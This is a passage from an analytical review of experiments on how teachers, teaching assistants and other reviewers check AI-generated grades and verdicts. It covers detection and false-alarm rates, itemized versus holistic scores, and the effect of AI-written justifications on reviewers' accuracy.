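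Goulas and colleagues report timing only for the whole 21-question survey, which took a median of 7.2 minutes, so it's unknown whether the AI label made teachers check the score more quickly.

### Correct items beside a wrong total

The list of correct and incorrect parts is the design feature that matters most for comparing itemized and holistic review. Goulas and colleagues included it so that teachers could work out the fair score. If each part is worth two points, four correct parts make 8, and no number of fully correct parts makes 5.

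On average, teachers' final scores were still well away from the fair score. Accurate itemized information beside a holistic score evidently doesn't ensure that people recalculate the score. Some may have started from the 5 and adjusted it until it seemed reasonable.

But some of the gap may reflect disagreement about the fair score. A teacher might give partial credit for an incorrect part or consider one part more important than another. Some teachers commented that grades should take account of illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. Teachers saw randomly assigned labels, so such disagreements should be about equally common under both labels and are unlikely to explain the label's effect. Goulas and colleagues also found similar effects when they moved the fair score up or down by one point. However, these disagreements make the average gap a poor measure of how many errors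 teachers missed.

Grading software could prevent this kind of error by calculating the total from the items. The remaining errors would be in the items, and the experiment didn't test whether people catch those. The list was always correct, and teachers had no reason to think the AI had produced it.

Suppose an AI wrongly marks two of the four correct parts as incorrect. Its verdicts add up to 4, and a teacher who checks the sum will find that it matches the total. To catch the error, the teacher has to read the student's answers, as teaching assistants do when they check AI verdicts criterion by criterion.

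The experiment doesn't show whether the list helped, because every teacher saw it. The gaps might have been much larger without it. Testing that would require a second group given the same exercise and suggested score but no list.

### Whether teachers saw the strict AI as competent

After giving their score, teachers rated the original grader's ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers deferred to the harsh AI score because they saw the AI as competent and accountable. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou told Monash Business School.

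The evidence comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something else, such as perceived ability. The part that passes through ability is

effect of the AI label on perceived ability × association of perceived ability with the gap.

Goulas and colleagues estimate this part at 0.218 points, or 73% of the label's 0.300-point effect, and the part for responsibility at 0.143 points, or 47%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the perceptions overlap, so they aren't separate shares of the effect.

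The product is positive if both factors are positive or both are negative. The explanation requires both to be positive, so teachers must have rated the AI as more able than the colleague. But Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the colleague as more able in both scenarios, and Megalokonomou said the same in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026). If that is right, a positive product would mean that teachers with a lower opinion of the grader's ability ended further from the fair score, the opposite of what we would expect if they were deferring to competence.

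The ratings suggest another explanation. Teachers' opinion of the AI hardly changed between the harsh and lenient scenarios, but they seem to have thought less of the colleague who graded harshly. They may have corrected the harsh colleague more because they disapproved of him or her, rather than because they trusted the AI. This is also speculative, since teachers gave the ratings after their own score, and those who had kept the 5 had a reason to rate its source favorably. Goulas and colleagues describe the mediation results as suggestive.

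Other research on AI labels gives no reason to expect that people generally defer to AI. When the Cambridge-led team shortened AI feedback to the length of human feedback, staff and students couldn't tell the two apart, according to 张, but they thought less of the AI feedback once they knew its source. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice higher when it had an expert label than when it had no label.

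Those studies measured opinions, which can differ from how much people rely on the advice. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight when they made their own judgments. People can therefore rely too much on advice labeled as AI in one task and too little in another.

### No correct scores, and one score per teacher

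Every suggested score was wrong, so the experiment could not measure how often teachers reject a correct one. Goulas and colleagues could have measured this false-alarm rate by also showing some teachers a suggested 8 for an answer with four correct parts.

Each teacher reviewed only one suggested score, in a survey with no consequences for a real student, so the experiment can't show how teachers would behave after seeing an AI make several mistakes or after an evening of grading. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could make teachers rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

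The same researchers have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), that addresses several of these problems. They plan to have about 1,500 teachers grade several short exercises with no AI suggestion, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with information about the rubric and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI grades will be correct, so the researchers can measure how often teachers reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice. They can also measure how much an AI grade shifts teachers' judgment by comparing against grades given without a suggestion. The registry lists no results yet. The trial will test whether a short explanation improves teachers' review of a holistic grade, but the explanation won't give them separate verdicts to check.

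### When the label is on the work

An AI label can also describe the work under review. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not others.

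Participants looked longer at the labeled passages. The increase was negligible for very short passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage. Their eyes moved in steps of about the same length with and without the label. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter steps as a sign of closer reading, so they conclude that people spent more time on the code without reading it more thoroughly.

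Suspicion of AI may not be the only reason for the extra time. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some went back and forth between the two to check the code against the prompt. The unlabeled passages had no prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of believing an AI wrote the code from the effect of seeing the prompt.

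A reviewer who distrusts AI-written code can examine the code itself, but a teacher who distrusts an AI's score has to examine the student's work. Goulas and colleagues didn't record whether teachers did so. Spending more time on the code also doesn't guarantee better detection. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but didn't measure how many the participants found.

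## Teaching assistants checking AI verdicts criterion by criterion

FeedbackWriter, a grading tool built at the University of Michigan, gives teaching assistants a separate AI verdict on each item of a detailed rubric, rather than a single score like the one the Greek teachers reviewed. Lu, Ju and colleagues tested it in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 assistants (*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, 2026). The assistants changed about one verdict in nine.

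The trial doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the assistants caught, because nobody established which verdicts were wrong. Two smaller experiments had an answer key, and in both, reviewers caught fewer than half of the wrong grades.

### One rubric item on the screen

One assignment asked students to analyze a government policy at a time when more people prefer oat milk. A rubric item required them to identify almond milk and oat milk as "substitutes in consumption", meaning that people buy one in place of the other. Some students wrote only that the two were substitutes.

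For each item, OpenAI's GPT-4o model carries out three steps, and the assistant sees the result of each:

1. It picks out the sentences in which the student tries to address the item. The tool highlights them in the essay, and the assistant can move the highlight.
2. It decides whether the essay meets the item. A colored checkbox shows the verdict, and the assistant can click to flip it.
3. It drafts a comment, which is praise for a "met" item and a guiding question for a "not met" one. Flipping the verdict switches the draft to the other kind. A stock comment from earlier semesters appears beside it.

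The comment field that the student will see starts empty, so the teaching assistant has to insert one of the AI's suggestions or write a new comment. When one student left out "in consumption", an assistant inserted the AI's comment and added, "What kind of substitutes are they?"

The AI's verdict is already filled in when the teaching assistant opens the essay, so it stands unless the assistant changes it. Lu and colleagues call unchanged verdicts "approved" but describe no separate step for confirming them, so assistants may not have checked all of them.

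### What the assistants changed

Students wrote two essays and revised each one after receiving comments. The assistants graded all 1,366 drafts. For the first assignment, some assistants used the full tool and the rest used a version without AI suggestions. The groups swapped for the second assignment.

Teaching assistants with AI suggestions graded 703 drafts, keeping 21,523 of the AI's verdicts (88.7%) and changing 2,747 (11.3%). Michigan Engineering's news article, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, gives these figures as 88% and 12%. The true share of changes may be lower, since the paper's averages per essay add up to only about 1,990 changes, or 8%. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

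Assistants changed about 4.6 of the 35 verdicts per essay (13%) on the first assignment but only 0.7 (2%) on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics. For example, an item that asked students to discuss policies "as discussed in class" was changed to ask for at least two policies from a list. That explanation is plausible, but the groups had swapped between assignments, so different assistants checked the AI's verdicts each time, and the second group may have checked less carefully. The paper doesn't report the AI's accuracy separately for each assignment, which would help settle the question.

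A lack of changes can also mean that people saw no point in making them. The assistants repositioned only 11 highlights in the whole trial. In interviews, they said they rarely bothered because they used the highlights only to find evidence. They used the verdicts to assign scores, so they had more reason to correct those.

### Careful and careless review with the same override rate

Suppose an AI grader returns 1,000 verdicts, of which 150 are wrong, and two assistants each change 120 of them. The careful assistant mostly changes wrong verdicts, while the careless one changes verdicts regardless of whether they are wrong, so only about 18 of the careless assistant's changes fall on wrong verdicts.

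| Invented example | Careful assistant | Careless assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed | 120 (12%) | 120 (12%) |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 110 | 18 |
| Right verdicts spoiled | 10 | 102 |
| Detection rate | 73% | 12% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.2% | 12% |
| Errors after review | 50 | 234 |

The careful assistant removes two thirds of the errors, and the careless one adds 84. A log of overrides would look identical for both.

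The trial allows a rough upper limit on the share of AI errors the assistants caught. Lu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scoring by having one expert mark 60 randomly chosen essays on all 35 items, and GPT-4o agreed with 84.6% of the expert's 2,100 verdicts. If the expert was always right and the AI was wrong equally often on the essays the assistants reviewed, 15.4% of its verdicts were wrong. The assistants changed 11.3% of the verdicts, so they caught at most 73% of the errors, even if every change was a correction. The limit is about 53% with the lower count of changes, and the real rate could be far below either figure.

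Lu and colleagues didn't compare the expert's verdicts with the assistants' changes. For essays that both had marked, that comparison would have given a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Lu and colleagues also cite the assistants' 88.7% agreement as support for using GPT-4o to score essays, but this is weak support because the assistants could see GPT-4o's verdicts.

### A wrong "met" is harder to notice

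In 24 interview sessions, teaching assistants said that they made their own judgment before checking the AI's and that its mistakes were easy to correct. They found it too strict overall but preferred that to leniency. When the AI wrongly marks an item as missing, the assistant can find the passage that meets it, but nothing prompts the assistant to look when the AI wrongly marks an item as met. One assistant said that in such a case, "I might skip over something."

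The tool's design may add to this problem. A "not met" verdict usually calls for a comment, so the assistant has to think about the item, while a "met" verdict requires no action. Assistants inserted an average of 3.4 critical AI comments per essay and 0.9 positive ones.

Lu and colleagues suggest making AI graders stricter for this reason. But assistants can only describe the errors they noticed. If they often overlooked wrong "met" verdicts, the AI would have seemed stricter to them than it was. The expert's check gives some reason to suspect they did. GPT-4o's recall, the share of one kind of item (either met or unmet) that it identified correctly, was 85.6%. This is very close to its overall accuracy, so its error rate on the other kind must have been similar, unless that kind was rare. Lu and colleagues also report that the AI often accepted the plain word "substitutes", which instructors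 would not accept.

### Better revisions in the same grading time

Grading took about as long with AI suggestions as without them, although Lu and colleagues don't report the times. The assistants wrote more with the suggestions, an average of 286 words per essay compared with 157 without them. The expert, who gave only verdicts and no comments, needed more than 13 hours for 60 essays. That is about 13 minutes per essay, or 22 seconds per verdict, which gives some idea of how long a careful independent check takes.

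Students who received AI-assisted feedback wrote better revisions, by half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). Their average score rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the final one, while the average for students whose assistants had no AI suggestions rose from 50% to 67%. After adjusting for differences such as first-draft quality, the advantage was about five percentage points, or roughly two rubric items.

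GPT-4o assigned these scores using the same procedure that had produced the assistants' AI verdicts. A student who followed a mistaken AI comment could therefore gain credit for it. After the revision, students took a test, which people graded without knowing who had received which feedback. The two groups' results did not differ significantly. The test doesn't support Michigan Engineering's description of the trial as evidence that AI assistance can improve learning outcomes.

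The better revisions also don't show that the assistants caught the AI's mistakes. Students may have benefited simply from getting more comments, most of which were probably right.

### Who was wrong in 53 disagreements

When a person and an AI disagree about a criterion, the person may have made the mistake, or the criterion may be unclear. Chen, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI*, studied such disagreements in mathematics exercises from an electrical engineering course at an Australian university. They divided the grading of 15 exercises into 71 yes/no questions, such as whether the student correctly identified a system as linear, and applied them to 50 submissions.

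Two of the researchers, who also taught the course, first answered the questions independently. They gave the same answer 83% of the time, then discussed the rest and agreed on a key. Measured against that key, the more experienced teacher had been right 93.8% of the time and the newer one 86.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, was right 92.5% of the time. The researchers then sorted the cases in which Claude differed from the key. There were ten answers to each exercise, so the percentages correspond to 53 of 710 verdicts:

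| Cause | Share | Verdicts (calculated) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in interpretation | 49.1% | 26 | Claude objected to an unusual but acceptable notation |
| Oversights by the AI | 22.7% | 12 | Claude missed a minus sign |
| Unanticipated student approaches | 13.2% | 7 | The student used a valid method that the grading questions didn't cover |
| Misjudged simplifications | 7.5% | 4 | Claude rejected a correct value written in a different form |
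| Human errors | 7.5% | 4 | The agreed key was wrong and Claude was right |

Claude was clearly at fault in only 16 cases, which were the oversights and the misjudged simplifications. The people who wrote the grading questions share the blame for the seven unanticipated approaches. Disagreements between the two researchers had similar causes, with 73% due to differences in interpretation and 27% due to human error.

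An essay rubric probably leaves more room for interpretation than a question about a minus sign, so many of the economics assistants' changes may also have reflected a different reading of the rubric. Different readings may also explain many of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the expert, which occurred on 15.4% of verdicts.

Chen and colleagues compared separate gradings and didn't have anyone review Claude's verdicts, so their study doesn't give a detection rate. They also examined only disagreements, so if Claude and the researchers made the same mistake, it would count as correct. The four human errors still show that an AI verdict can expose a mistake that two people missed even after discussing the answer.

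### Drafts that arrive after grading

Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, tested AI help that teaching assistants saw only after they finished grading. Tufano and colleagues recommend the same order for code review. Eleven teaching assistants graded homework from 88 students in a machine learning course. When an assistant clicked "Done Grading", the tool showed a feedback draft by OpenAI's o4-mini for a randomly chosen half of the answers. The assistant could use the draft, edit it, or leave no comment.

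Drafts made assistants 10.8 percentage points more likely to comment but didn't clearly make them faster. Assistants spent 0.29 seconds more per character of feedback with a draft, which was not statistically significant (95% interval from 0.39 seconds less to 0.97 seconds more). The average without drafts was only 0.27 seconds, so a large change in either direction is still possible.

Total time probably increased, because assistants commented more often and wrote longer comments. The measure also leaves out every answer on which an assistant read a draft and then decided not to comment. Assistants left no comment on about two thirds of the answers that came with a draft.

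The drafts also served as a check on the assistants' own grades. Eight of the 11 assistants said drafts had pointed out errors they had missed, and assistants reported that they would reconsider the grade for 3.9% of the answers with a draft. Mahinpei and colleagues didn't establish whether the original grades were wrong, so 3.9% isn't the assistants' error rate. Because the assistants had already settled on a grade, these cases show where the AI changed someone's mind. FeedbackWriter's logs can't show this because they don't record what the assistant thought before seeing the verdict.

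### Detection rates from two studies with an answer key

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how often people noticed errors planted in AI grades. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with scores at least two points away, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to count.

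The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Experts who gave the middle agreement rating were counted as missing the error, though some of them may have doubted the score.

The experts caught 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low, the opposite of what the economics assistants' comments would suggest. The difference could be due to chance, since only nine scores were too high and 17 were too low. The experts had also already scored every criterion themselves, so they had a reason to question praise they disagreed with.

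Dong and colleagues report that experts rarely changed their own scores, even when they had spotted an error by the AI. That was often the right response, because they had scored the work before seeing the AI's scores. In FeedbackWriter, the AI's verdict stands unless the reviewer changes it, so doing nothing would leave the error in place.

One researcher set the answer key after reading the AI's comments, which could have favored the AI. But the experts told planted errors from correct scores about equally well when the researchers used keys based only on the experts' first ratings.

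Reviewing at these rates would not necessarily make a set of yes/no verdicts more accurate. A reviewer who corrected 44% of wrong verdicts and overturned 10% of right ones would reduce the number of errors only if more than 18.5% of the verdicts were wrong to begin with. The economics expert's marking implies that 15.4% were wrong. At that error rate, the reviewer would fix about 68 errors per 1,000 verdicts and create about 85.

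In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested yes/no verdicts, but on only one criterion. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through the website Prolific whether short messages from tutors praised students effectively, for example by crediting effort instead of ability. Experienced tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers. GPT-4's verdicts were wrong on four of every 20 messages.

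Because there were only two possible answers, people's error rates convert directly into detection and false-alarm rates. In the table, the row without AI shows how often people disagreed with the verdict GPT-4 would have given:

| What people saw | Wrong verdicts caught (tutors / others) | Right verdicts overturned (tutors / others) | Seconds per message (tutors / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 48% / 46% | 25% / 22% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
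| Verdict only | 34% / 25% | 21% / 13% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Verdict and highlights | 35% / 21% | 20% / 10% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Verdict and written reasons | 25% / 20% | 16% / 12% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Verdict, highlights and reasons | 28% / 16% | 16% / 8% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

Tutors who saw only the verdict were right about 70% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. For every 1,000 verdicts, they would correct 68 of the 200 errors and change 165 correct verdicts to wrong ones. The tutors caught more errors than the other participants, but they overturned so many correct verdicts that they were less accurate overall.

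The task was hard for both groups, who were right only about 70% of the time without AI. By design, GPT-4 was right on the first five messages in every set, which may have encouraged people to trust it. The economics assistants had earned top grades in the course and trained for a semester in giving feedback, so they may have done considerably better.

Written reasons made people less likely to overturn a verdict, whether it was right or wrong. They had no significant effect on accuracy and added several seconds per message. Highlights also slowed people down and had no significant effect on either kind of mistake. FeedbackWriter shows a highlighted passage and a drafted comment with every verdict. The comments may likewise have made its teaching assistants less likely to overturn verdicts, including wrong ones.

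## Does splitting a grade into items help people see its errors?

No published experiment seems to have compared how many errors reviewers catch when the same AI grade is shown as a single score and as separate items. The nearest evidence is mixed. Students located more errors in a worked solution when they saw it one step at a time. But people who checked facts with an AI's verdict and reasons for each claim did worse than people without help when the AI was wrong.

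Two experiments described earlier come close to testing this. Gao and colleagues compared a bare recommendation on a code change with one that came with comments, but they reported only how often people agreed with the recommendation. The experiment on tutors' praise compared verdicts with and without written reasons, but it used only one criterion, so the verdict couldn't be split into items.

### The closest comparison

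The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind come even closer to testing this question. Their AI divided a sentence into factual claims, searched the web for evidence, rated each claim, and then rated the whole sentence. One group of about 70 people saw only the overall rating. A second group of about 70 also saw the evidence, the list of claims, and the AI's reasoning and verdict on each. The results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and its overall rating was right for 60.5% of them.

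| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Overall rating only | significantly higher than without help | lower, but not significantly |
| Overall rating, claim verdicts, reasoning and evidence | 86% | significantly lower than without help |

People who saw the itemized version accepted more of the AI's correct ratings and more of its mistakes. Jain and colleagues say this is why people's overall accuracy didn't improve. If the two effects canceled exactly, accuracy on the AI's mistakes would have fallen from 61.5% to around 39%.

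This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of itemizing. Jain and colleagues compared people who saw each version with people who had no help, but didn't compare the two versions directly. A significant drop with the itemized version and a nonsignificant drop with the other don't establish that the itemized version was worse. The itemized version also added quotations and reasoning, so the separate verdicts may not have caused the harm. People also did significantly worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw only the overall rating and a confidence figure, with nothing itemized.

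A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same AI grades and the same amount of time. One group would see only the total score, while the other would see the verdict on each item. The test would need to include correct grades, wrong grades, and grades whose errors cancel out in the total. Both groups would need to answer the same question, such as what the score should be.

### Seeing errors better or objecting more often

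Suppose itemizing raises a reviewer's detection rate from 50% to 70%. The errors may have become easier to see, or the reviewer may simply have become readier to object. Signal detection theory calls the ability to tell right from wrong *sensitivity*, and measures it as

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52, and 2% becomes −2.05.

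In this invented example, an AI returns 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Single score | Items: sees errors better | Items: objects more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 2% | 6.3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.05 | 2.58 | 2.05 |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Right verdicts spoiled | 18 | 18 | 57 |
| Errors after review | 68 | 48 | 87 |

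Both itemized reviews catch 70 errors. One leaves the grades better than the original review did, and the other leaves them worse.

Chen and colleagues tested five AI overseers and found the second pattern, though only in machines. As the accounts of the checking grew more elaborate, the overseers' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while their sensitivity stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Labeling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described cut the odds of a false rejection by about two thirds.

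Giving people reasons for a grade may instead lead them to overturn it less often. In the experiment on praise, tutors who saw written reasons overturned fewer verdicts, both right and wrong. Their sensitivity was roughly 0.32, compared with 0.39 for tutors who saw only the verdict, so the reasons seem mainly to have made tutors less willing to object.

### Smaller checks

The simplest argument for itemizing is that reviewers can check a specific item more easily than an overall grade. For example, a reviewer can check whether an essay cites two sources without weighing everything else that went into its grade of 7 out of 10.

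*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives this argument some support. It tested 125 students on AI-written solutions to grade-school word problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats: ordinary text, or the same reasoning shown one step at a time, as lines of pseudo-code, or as a diagram. Nine of the ten solutions had a planted error, and students had to say which step was wrong. They were looking for errors in the solutions themselves, with no AI grade to review.

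| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

In their summary, Zhou and colleagues call the first column of results an error detection rate, but it also counts the one correct solution. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. We can't tell from these figures alone whether students got better at seeing errors or just called more solutions wrong.

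The second column is more convincing because a student who objects without seeing the error still has to guess which step is wrong. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. Students who read ordinary text accepted at most about 29% of the wrong solutions. Even if the one-step format had made students object to all of those and guess, the increase would have been only about 7 percentage points, but it was 13.

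The new formats also added colors, a summary of the problem and a side-by-side layout, so splitting the text may not explain all of the improvement. The advantage of the one-step format was barely significant for both measures (p = 0.047 and 0.045). The paper reports the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

People may not use small items even when they have them to check. The Greek teachers had a correct list of right and wrong answers beside the suggested score, but their own scores were still well away from the fair one.

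### Disagreements with a location

A reviewer who gives an essay 6 when the AI gave it 7 knows only that the scores differ. With itemized grades, the reviewer can see which criterion caused the difference and reread the relevant passage.

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a teacher graded handwritten exams without seeing the AI's grades, then revisited the questions on which the two differed. For one student, the teacher raised the grades on two answers from 0 to 0.5 after deciding that the rubric supported the AI's partial credit. On other questions the teacher kept the original 0, and in one case chose a grade between the two. Because the teacher was judging disagreements with their own grades, the final grades aren't an independent answer key.

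A larger audit, *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), found problems that a comparison of scores could miss. Independent reviewers checked an AI's grading of 3,851 answers. More than 90% of the AI's scores were within one point of the reviewer's, but the reviewers judged 10.67% of its evaluations incorrect and another 9.55% only acceptable. In some of these evaluations, the AI penalized valid methods that weren't in the rubric, and in others it gave credit for explanations that followed the expected steps but contained faulty reasoning.

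Fewer than 10% of the scores were more than a point off, so at least a few of the incorrect evaluations must have had scores that were a point off or less. The number could be much larger, but it can't be calculated from these percentages.

An overall preference can also hide opposite judgments on individual criteria. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human judgments of 2,205 pairs of AI responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In 10.2% of the pairs, the annotator preferred different responses on different criteria.

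The teacher in the exam study could locate disagreements because the blind grades already existed. A reviewer who starts from the AI's verdicts has no other grades to compare them with. Itemizing can show this reviewer where to look for an error, but the reviewer still has to judge each item independently to find it.

### One impression across every item

Separate criteria are also supposed to reduce the halo effect, in which a grader who admires an essay's style, for example, may become too generous about its evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch trace this concern to 1920 research on human ratings.

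How much splitting a grade into items helps a reviewer depends on whether the reviewer checks each item independently. Suppose a grade has three wrong verdicts and the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each. If the checks are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the reviewer judges all three from a single impression, the chance is still 60%.

None of the experiments described here measured halo in people who review AI grades. Two studies with AI judges didn't show much benefit from separating criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had AI judges read either one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once, and the main conclusions were the same either way. Mikhailov and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 100-point measure of agreement with human choices. Separate judgments scored 0.2 points lower than joint ones when the AI gave only verdicts,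 and 3.0 points lower when it also gave reasons.

These results don't rule out halo in the AI's joint judgments. Each human annotator judged all five criteria for a pair of responses, so the human choices may contain halo too, and an AI without it could agree with them less.

Research on scoring directly compares holistic rubrics with analytic ones, which ask for a separate score on each criterion, but only for scoring from scratch. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared AI scores with existing human scores, both holistic and analytic. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the work identically and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

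In a study of one argumentative essay task, scoring criteria separately didn't reliably bring AI scores closer to human scores. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.44 for the overall score and 0.36 to 0.50 across five criteria. A Llama model's agreement was 0.58 overall and 0.49 to 0.56 by criterion. The comparison is imperfect because the human scores came from two datasets whose criteria only partly matched. The study also can't show whether itemized or holistic grades help people catch errors, because nobody reviewed an existing grade.

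### More to read, and less outside the list

Reviewing an itemized grade doesn't have to take longer if itemizing only rearranges what the reviewer would have read anyway. In Zhou and colleagues' study, students spent slightly less time on the new formats than on ordinary text, although no difference between individual formats was statistically significant.

Extra explanation takes longer to review. If the reasons for ten criteria each took as long to read as those in the experiment on praise, they would add about 44 seconds per essay.

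A list may also draw attention away from what it omits, as may have happened to the developers who started from an AI review.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment included a related kind of error, a solution with a missing step. The format made no statistically significant difference for this or any other type of error. Each student saw only one example of each type, so there were about 31 judgments per type in each format. That is too few to tell whether showing the steps separately makes a missing step easier or harder to notice.

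### Whether reasons help people judge an answer

Many itemized grades come with a reason for each verdict. A good reason can help reviewers spot a mistake in the verdict, but reasons can also be persuasive enough to hide one. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure which effect is stronger.

Their measure uses two judgments of whether an AI's answer is right, one made from the answer alone and the other made with the AI's justification. It sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the judgment without the justification was correct. Balanced verifiability is the average accuracy with the justification across the groups:

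v_bal = (accuracy in group 1 + group 2 + group 3 + group 4) ÷ 4.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a reader accepts every answer. The reader's raw accuracy is 90%, but v_bal is 0.5, because the reader scores 100% in the two groups with right answers and 0% in the two with wrong answers. A reader who rejects every answer also scores 0.5. Objecting more often therefore doesn't by itself raise v_bal, though it would have raised raw accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

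In a small study, Zhu and colleagues also asked 19 undergraduates to judge AI answers to competition-level math problems. The answers came from a set of 40, half of which were wrong. Each student judged eight answers shown without a justification and eight shown with the AI's worked justification, and had no scratch paper or calculator. Students were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification.

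If the rates include every judgment, they correspond to 127 and 123 correct judgments out of 152. Treating the judgments as independent, the 95% interval for the effect of justifications runs from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 6. A study of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, and detecting a true difference of 2.7 points would take around 3,100 judgments in each condition. The result is evidence against a large benefit for students like these, but it doesn't establish that justifications hurt.

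The students weren't typical reviewers either. They had to pass a test of judging AI answers with justifications before taking part, so they were already good at the task. Zhu and colleagues report overall accuracy, which combines missed errors with false alarms. Their main aim was to check whether AI raters could stand in for people, and the two groups agreed moderately well, with a kappa of about 0.5.

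The rest of the research used AI raters. Rewriting justifications as numbered steps lowered v_bal slightly on grade-school problems and had small, mixed effects on harder ones. In Zhou and colleagues' study, however, a stepwise format helped students on the same kind of grade-school problem. People may gain more than AI models from a layout that helps them keep their place, but the studies also measured different things.

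Adding information helped the AI raters more than rearranging it. When a stronger model checked each factual claim in a justification and marked the doubtful ones, v_bal rose by 0.026 to 0.086 on two sets of factual questions. A justification marked this way is close to an itemized grade, and it helped because the verdicts added knowledge that the original justification lacked. Jain and colleagues found that people benefited from quoted evidence, which also suggests that reviewers need something to check a claim against.

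### Equally clear reasons for right and wrong verdicts

Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether the reasons an AI gives for its wrong verdicts look different from those it gives for its right ones. AI judges had compared pairs of responses on each criterion and explained their choices. Annotators then read 390 of these explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the responses or the original request. They had to say whether each explanation supported the first response, the second, or a tie.

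Annotators could identify the AI's verdict from 86.6% of the explanations for wrong verdicts and 84.7% of those for right ones. When the AI was wrong, only about 2% of its explanations pointed to the correct verdict. The annotators flagged reasoning that contradicted its conclusion in 1.8% of all explanations. A reviewer who checks only whether the reasons support the verdict would therefore miss most wrong verdicts.

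This doesn't measure how many errors people catch when they can see the work, because the annotators couldn't check the explanations against anything. A verdict counted as "wrong" if it differed from a human annotator's choice, and people can disagree about criteria such as naturalness. In some explanations, the AI also stated its preference outright, which made the verdict easy to identify. But when the researchers masked such wording and had a language model infer the verdict, it still inferred the AI's choice from 59% of the explanations for wrong verdicts, and the human annotator's choice from 22.5%.

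The explanations for wrong verdicts did differ in one respect, as they covered less of the human annotator's reasoning. They scored 21 to 23 out of 100 on an automated measure of that coverage, compared with 36 to 39 for right verdicts. A reviewer could notice the omissions only by examining the work and thinking through the reasons independently.

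## How far the results carry over to other errors, reviewers and AI graders

The detection rates in these experiments probably don't apply to people who review grades from a current AI grader. Most of the experiments contained many errors, often planted, and the AI help usually came from outdated models. Errors in real grades may be rarer and harder to see, and some AI graders now judge individual criteria about as well as trained people do.

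### When only 2% of verdicts are wrong

The invented reviewer who catches 60% of wrong verdicts and overturns 5% of correct ones slightly improved a set of 1,000 verdicts when 10% were wrong. If only 2% are wrong, the same reviewer corrects 12 of the 20 errors but overturns 49 of the 980 correct verdicts, which leaves 57 errors. To avoid increasing the number of errors, the reviewer could overturn no more than 0.60 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.2%, of the correct verdicts.

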